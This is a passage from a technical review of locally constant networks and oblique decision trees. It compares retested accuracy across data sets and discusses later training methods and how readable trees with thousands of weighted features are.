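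To find gradients, DGT turns these scores into a soft weighting of the leaves. It also uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the derivative of each test's answer as 1 when z lies between −1 and 1, and as 0 elsewhere, so the gradient is only approximate. An input can thus adjust any node whose cut it lies close to, even one that is not on its path. DGT can also multiply several weight matrices together to form the nodes' weights. This doesn't expand what the tree can express, but it cut the error on one data set, Ailerons, from 1.90 to 1.72.

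The table gives six of the classification results. HIV and Bace scores are AUCs, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Data set | Features | Training examples | LCN | DGT | TAO | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 2,048 | 32,901 | 0.738 | 0.712 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Bace | 2,048 | 1,210 | 0.791 | 0.767 | 0.734 | 0.697 |
| Protein | 357 | 14,895 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 57.5 |
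| MNIST | 780 | 48,000 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| Letter | 16 | 10,500 | 66.3 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 70.1 |
| ForestCover | 54 | 371,846 | 67.1 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 77.9 |

On the molecular data set HIV, LCN's score in the retest was slightly above Lee and Jaakkola's own and the best of any method. On Bace, the other molecular data set, its score fell from 0.839 to 0.791, still ahead of DGT and TAO. The TAO scores on these two data sets match Lee and Jaakkola's to the third decimal, so Karthikeyan and colleagues probably reused those scores, which shouldn't count as a second measurement.

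Elsewhere, LCN usually did worse than DGT and TAO. By average score, DGT beat LCN on 9 of the 12 classification data sets, and TAO beat it on 10. LCN beat CART on 8. On Letter, a letter-recognition data set, LCN trailed TAO by 21 percentage points. In regression, LCN did not converge on the Microsoft data set. On the other seven regression data sets, DGT had a lower error than LCN on five and tied with it on one, while TAO had a lower error than LCN on six.

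On PDBbind, the exception in TAO's record, LCN and DGT both reached an RMSE of 1.39, against 1.45 for TAO. LCN's result was a clear improvement on the 1.508 that Lee and Jaakkola had reported. But ridge regression, which fits a single weighted sum of the features to the whole data set, scored 1.35 and beat every tree in the retest. The original paper had no such baseline, and PDBbind, its only regression task, is a poor data set for showing the value of a tree.

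Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest that LCN falls behind because a network with a given number of neurons can produce only some of the trees whose depth equals that number. The results fit this explanation. On Letter, a ten-neuron network has 205 weights to set all its tests, while an unrestricted tree of depth 10 has 16,368 weights and 10,500 examples to learn them from. On Bace, the unrestricted tree would have about 2.1 million weights and only 1,210 molecules to learn them from, so a method that shares weights has the advantage.

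They did not test this explanation. They could have given the network many more neurons, or trained DGT with shared weights to see whether it dropped to LCN's level. Poor optimisation could account for some of the gap. On ForestCover, LCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across runs, six times that of DGT, and LCN failed on Microsoft because training failed. The limits of a linear g are an unlikely cause, since the retest allowed hidden layers.

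### Later methods for training hard oblique trees

Later researchers have tried to keep the unrestricted tree without approximating the gradients. In *Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation*, Mao, Ren and colleagues (2025) rewrote hard oblique trees exactly in terms of ReLUs and a search for the smallest value, then trained the whole tree by gradient-based optimisation. Panda and colleagues had done something similar in 2024 with their leaf-scoring network, DTSemNet. A fuller version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026 as *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*.

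DTSemNet can be trained without annealing because its leaf scores change continuously with the weights. In the earlier example, the input (2, 1) gives leaf scores of 10, 8, 5 and 5. Only the root test would have to change for the input to reach the leaf scoring 8, and that leaf is behind by 2, the value of z at the root. As training lowers this value, the gap shrinks steadily, and the second leaf overtakes the first exactly when the input crosses the root's cut. Each class takes the highest score among its leaves. The leaves scoring 10 and 8 hold the answer 0 and the other two hold 1, so class 0 scores 10 and class 1 scores 5. Gradient descent works on these class scores, and the class with the highest score is always the one that the hard tree would choose.

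Regression is harder because choosing a single leaf and using its prediction brings back the jump. In 2024 Panda and colleagues worked around this with one straight-through step, but their trees did worse than TAO's on three of five data sets. The 2026 version uses a form of annealing that starts by blending the predictions of the four highest-scoring leaves and gradually reduces the number to one. It then freezes the tests and adjusts only the leaves. With a linear formula in each leaf, the new trees beat TAO's on four of the same five data sets. On PDBbind they reached an RMSE of 1.34 with only four leaves, about the same as ridge regression.

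In classification, DTSemNet had the highest accuracy on all eight data sets that its authors took from earlier work on TAO. Its average lead was 1.4 percentage points over DGT and 1.0 over TAO. It scored 89.2% on Letter and 96.2% on MNIST. It also came first or tied for first on all 14 smaller data sets, using trees of depth 4 or less. Training on MNIST took about five minutes, similar to DGT. The published time for TAO is 20 minutes, but on a different computer.

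The 2026 DTSemNet paper does not use LCN as a baseline. It cites LCN only in the introduction, in a list of methods that make "soft" decisions and lose accuracy when hardened. That description fits LCN early in annealing, but the finished network is already hard. Karthikeyan and colleagues had run LCN on the same eight classification data sets, which allows an indirect comparison. DTSemNet scores higher on all eight, by 1.1 points on Protein and 22.9 on Letter. Its classification tests did not include HIV or Bace, so the two methods can't be compared in this way on the kind of data where LCN did best.

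## How readable the resulting trees are and how later researchers used the idea

Random forest was more accurate than LCN on all five of the original data sets, so the main reason to choose LCN is that it converts to a single tree. Lee and Jaakkola say the conversion is meant to make the model interpretable. Every prediction comes with the chain of tests that led to it. Whether a person can follow that chain depends on how many tests there are and how long each one is.

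### Reading a tree with 2,048 features

With the lender's tree, one sentence can explain a refusal by stating that the applicant's income did not exceed 50. In a 12-level tree for molecules, a prediction involves 12 tests with 2,048 weights each, or 24,576 weights in total. The features are zeros and ones, so only the substructures a molecule contains affect the sums. Checking the prediction by hand for a molecule with 50 of these substructures would still mean adding up 600 weights.

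Lee and Jaakkola drew one of their oblique decision trees, for the HIV data set, with four levels, 15 tests and 16 leaves. They scaled each node's weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, and showed only the largest ones. They labelled each leaf with its rank among the 16 by predicted probability, since AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A chemist can see from the drawing which leaves hold the more likely candidates, but not how likely they are. Lee and Jaakkola offered the drawing as a "proof of concept" and said that a complete visualisation would take more engineering.

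The weights missing from such a drawing can change the result of a test. If the absolute values of the visible weights at a node add up to 0.3, those of the hidden weights add up to 0.7. Because each feature is 0 or 1, the hidden weights can move the sum by as much as 0.7 in one direction. The visible weights determine the result only when they put the molecule more than 0.7 from the threshold. The drawing therefore gives an impression of which features matter to the tree, but verifying a prediction requires the full list of weights. On HIV, LCN's accuracy also kept rising with depth, so a tree small enough to draw loses some of the accuracy that made the method attractive.

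A reader could also examine the network instead of the tree, since it has only 12 neurons compared with the tree's 4,095 tests. But each neuron still assigns weights to 2,048 features, and later neurons depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

### Leaves that no training molecule reaches

Most leaves in a deep tree are empty. Lee and Jaakkola counted the leaves that molecules in the Bace dataset reached at five tree depths. In the table, "new" leaves are those that at least one test molecule reached but no training molecule reached.

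| Depth | Possible leaves | Reached in training | New leaves in testing | Test molecules in new leaves | AUC, new leaves | AUC, other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 72 | 5 | 4.0% | 0.860 | 0.851 |
| 9 | 512 | 58 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 85 | 11 | 7.2% | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 103 | 8 | 5.9% | 0.773 | 0.843 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 86 | 11 | 7.9% | 0.889 | 0.839 |

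Between depths 8 and 12, the number of possible leaves grows sixteenfold, but the number that training molecules reach rises only from 72 to 86. A binary tree with 86 occupied leaves has exactly 85 nodes at which the training molecules split up. At every other node, either all arriving molecules take the same branch or none arrive. Deleting those other nodes would make the depth-12 tree easier to read, cutting it from 4,095 tests to 85 without changing its prediction for any training molecule.

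Shortening the tree could change the answers for new molecules. At depth 12, 7.9% of test molecules, or about 12 out of roughly 150, fall in new leaves. In the shortened tree, each of them would end up in one of the 86 remaining leaves, which may hold a different answer. A user therefore has to choose between a tree short enough to study and one that matches the network everywhere.

Keeping all the leaves makes it unclear whether to trust the empty ones. In a tree built by CART, a leaf's value summarises the training examples that reached it, so a reader can check how many there were and what their outcomes were. In LCN, the function g computes the value from the network's derivatives, even in occupied leaves. A reader can still compare an occupied leaf's value with the training molecules in that leaf, which number 14 on average at depth 12, but an empty leaf has no training molecules for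 comparison.

Lee and Jaakkola concluded that the network seemed to control these leaves properly. The AUC was higher in new leaves than in the others at four of the five depths, but each figure is based on between 2 and 12 molecules. A cautious user could store the 86 activation patterns from training and flag any molecule that produces a different one. Similarly, Monke and colleagues suggest using the trees they extract from ordinary networks to count the examples that produce each pattern and find regions where the network needs more data.

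### Exact checking and human understanding

A model can be called interpretable because its form allows exact checks or because a person can follow its reasoning. LCN fits the first sense much better than the second.

*Building Transparent Models* (Lee, 2021), a doctoral thesis that Jaakkola supervised, treats transparency as a set of formal properties that a model either has or lacks. These include being an oblique decision tree and behaving like a simple model, such as a linear one, near each input. The thesis also covers certificates of robustness, which guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the prediction. Lee contrasts these properties with a "human-centric approach" and considers them particularly suitable for verifying facts, or where people would struggle to judge an explanation, as with models that outperform humans.

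One example is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to an input that would change the answer. In the two-neuron example, the input (2, 1) gets the answer 0, and two of the tree's four leaves hold the answer 1. Each leaf is a region with flat sides, so finding its nearest point to the input is a standard optimisation problem. Reaching one of these two leaves requires raising x₂ from 1 to just over 8/3, a distance of about 1.67. The nearest point in the other is just past (1, 2), about 1.41 away. The explanation is therefore that lowering x₁ and raising x₂, each by the same amount slightly over 1, would change the answer to 1. The calculation also guarantees that no change shorter than 1.41 can alter the answer.

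A computer can do the same for a tree with 2,048 features, and the user never has to look at the weights. The search is harder for molecules because every feature must be 0 or 1, and the best combination may not correspond to any molecule that a chemist could make. Monke and colleagues name counterfactuals and the distance to the next region among the explanations that exact trees make possible, but leave both for future work.

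Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, warns that oblique splits can make a tree's rules harder to interpret, especially when many features have nonzero weights. Marton's own example, a tree for credit applications, refuses customers who already have a loan, then those with a balance below 10,354.5, and then approves the remaining customers who are older than 26.5. Each test uses one feature, and a bank clerk could apply all three from memory. Marton cites Cynthia Rudin's 2019 work for the view that trees are more transparent and easier to verify than other models, but a tree whose tests each have 2,048 weights is only easier to verify.

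Single-feature tests can also make a tree hard to read, as the staircase in the lender's example showed. An oblique test is probably more readable than single-feature tests when it uses two features, but almost certainly not when it uses 2,048. The dispute over oblique trees is therefore largely about how many features each test uses.

Marton also considers soft trees hard to interpret. That criticism applies to ALCN, which never becomes a hard tree, but not to a finished LCN.

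### Making the tests shorter

Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali had already addressed the length of the tests by using TAO to train sparse oblique trees, in which most of the weights at each node are exactly zero. TAO retrains each node as a separate linear classifier, so it can use the standard L1 penalty. This penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the error that training minimises, which drives the less useful weights to zero. A test might then involve ten features instead of 2,048, though the tree may be less accurate.

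Lee and Jaakkola did not use an L1 penalty in training, and LCN's weight sharing would make one less effective. Orfanos and Lelis noticed this problem in ordinary ReLU networks. An L1 penalty works well with one hidden layer because the weights it sets to zero are the weights of the tree's nodes. In later layers, a node's weights combine those of several neurons, so a feature disappears from the node only if all its contributions are zero or cancel out.

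LCN has one neuron per layer, so this affects every level of its tree except the first. If each of 12 neurons put weight on only ten features of its own, the test at a bottom-level node could still involve 120 features. That is far fewer than 2,048, but still a long test. Removing the links between neurons would keep every test at ten features, but all the nodes on a level would then apply the same test.

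In the thesis, Marton trains hard trees whose splits are axis-aligned instead of oblique, so each split tests only one feature. The training uses gradient descent with a straight-through estimator like the one in DGT, which makes the gradient approximate.

### Small control policies

Orfanos and Lelis applied the link between ReLU networks and trees to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They wanted to express policies, the rules for choosing actions, as short programs. An oblique tree is such a program, built from if-then-else statements and weighted sums.

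Their method, ReLU Synthesizer (RES), relies on actor-critic algorithms having two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Only the actor has to become a tree, so they kept it small and gave the critic two layers of 256 neurons. They did not use LCN because its annealing is hard to fit into continual learning.

The simplest result is a policy for a car that has to build up speed in a valley before it can climb out. The actor has one hidden neuron, which gives a tree with a single test on the car's position and velocity. Orfanos and Lelis saw that velocity dominated the formulas, so they simplified the policy to accelerating left if the car is moving left and accelerating right otherwise. The original policy scored 92.8 and the simplified one scored 92.2, and a score of 90 counts as solving the task. Lee and Jaakkola's drawing of the HIV tree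 also leaves out small weights, but they reported no accuracy for the shortened tests.

Orfanos and Lelis then compared RES with π-PRL, which learns policies through soft trees, on eight harder tasks, most of which involve simulated robots. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better. The last column is for actors with 32 neurons, after removing the paths that the policy never used.

| Task | π-PRL, depth 6 | RES, depth 6 | RES, 32 neurons |
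|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Walker2D | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 366 | 271 |
| BipedalWalker | 274 | 297 | 301 |
| Pendulum | −144.7 | −137.1 | −141.9 |

At depth 6, RES beat π-PRL on five tasks. Orfanos and Lelis count six, but by their scores π-PRL was also ahead on Walker2D. With 32 neurons, RES won on six. These larger policies could use 2³² paths, about 4.3 billion, but in practice used between roughly 200 and 5,000. As on Bace, this is a tiny fraction of the possible paths, but a program with thousands of branches is no longer short. Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that the higher-scoring policies may be harder to interpret.

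According to *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, DTSemNet's trees can also serve as policies. They matched ordinary neural networks on tasks with up to ten possible actions and 32 input features.

### Exact trees from networks already trained

Monke and colleagues start from a network that was trained without any plan to turn it into a tree. Their program, RENTT, runs the data through the network, records which activation patterns occur, and builds only the matching branches. They credit the idea of turning networks into trees to Nguyen and colleagues (2020) and Aytekin (2022), and do not cite LCN.

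The resulting trees give the same predictions as the networks, up to rounding. On eight small data sets, networks with 12 hidden neurons became trees with between 39 and 398 nodes. On ForestCover, which has 581,012 examples, a network with 96 hidden neurons became a tree with 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 per example. RENTT is fast for an exact method. Its running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with about 19 for Nguyen and colleagues' program.

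Exactness can make these trees harder to read, because the conversion copies every neuron, including those that make no practical difference to the output. The smallest tree, with 39 nodes, came from a network that Monke and colleagues trained to compute the absolute value of a single number x. A person would write this function with one test, whether x is negative, and two formulas, −x and x. A network trained on a weighted sum of three features, which needs no tests, became a tree with 48 nodes.

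Monke and colleagues admit that their trees are "too complex to understand" because each node combines several features. They instead use the trees to calculate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, by multiplying the feature's value by its weight in the leaf's linear formula. This method would not help with LCN because its leaves hold constants. Every feature has a weight of zero there, so only the tests along the path explain the prediction.

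RENTT's trees also have no branch for an activation pattern that did not occur in the data, so a new input can be left without a prediction. The user then has to keep the original network and add the missing branch from it. LCN's full tree has a leaf for every possible pattern, so it always gives a prediction, but no training example supports the prediction for a pattern that did not occur in training.

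### Evidence from readers

All these judgements about readability are based on the form of the trees. Lee and Jaakkola did not report testing whether chemists, or anyone else, could use the HIV tree. Orfanos and Lelis write that they, like Lee and Jaakkola, assumed oblique trees to be inherently interpretable, and that future research needs to evaluate that assumption. In a thesis, Marton judges interpretability by the size and simplicity of the trees. Monke and colleagues also leave a user study for later. They cite a 2025 survey by Suh and colleagues, who found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI had validated their explanations with people.
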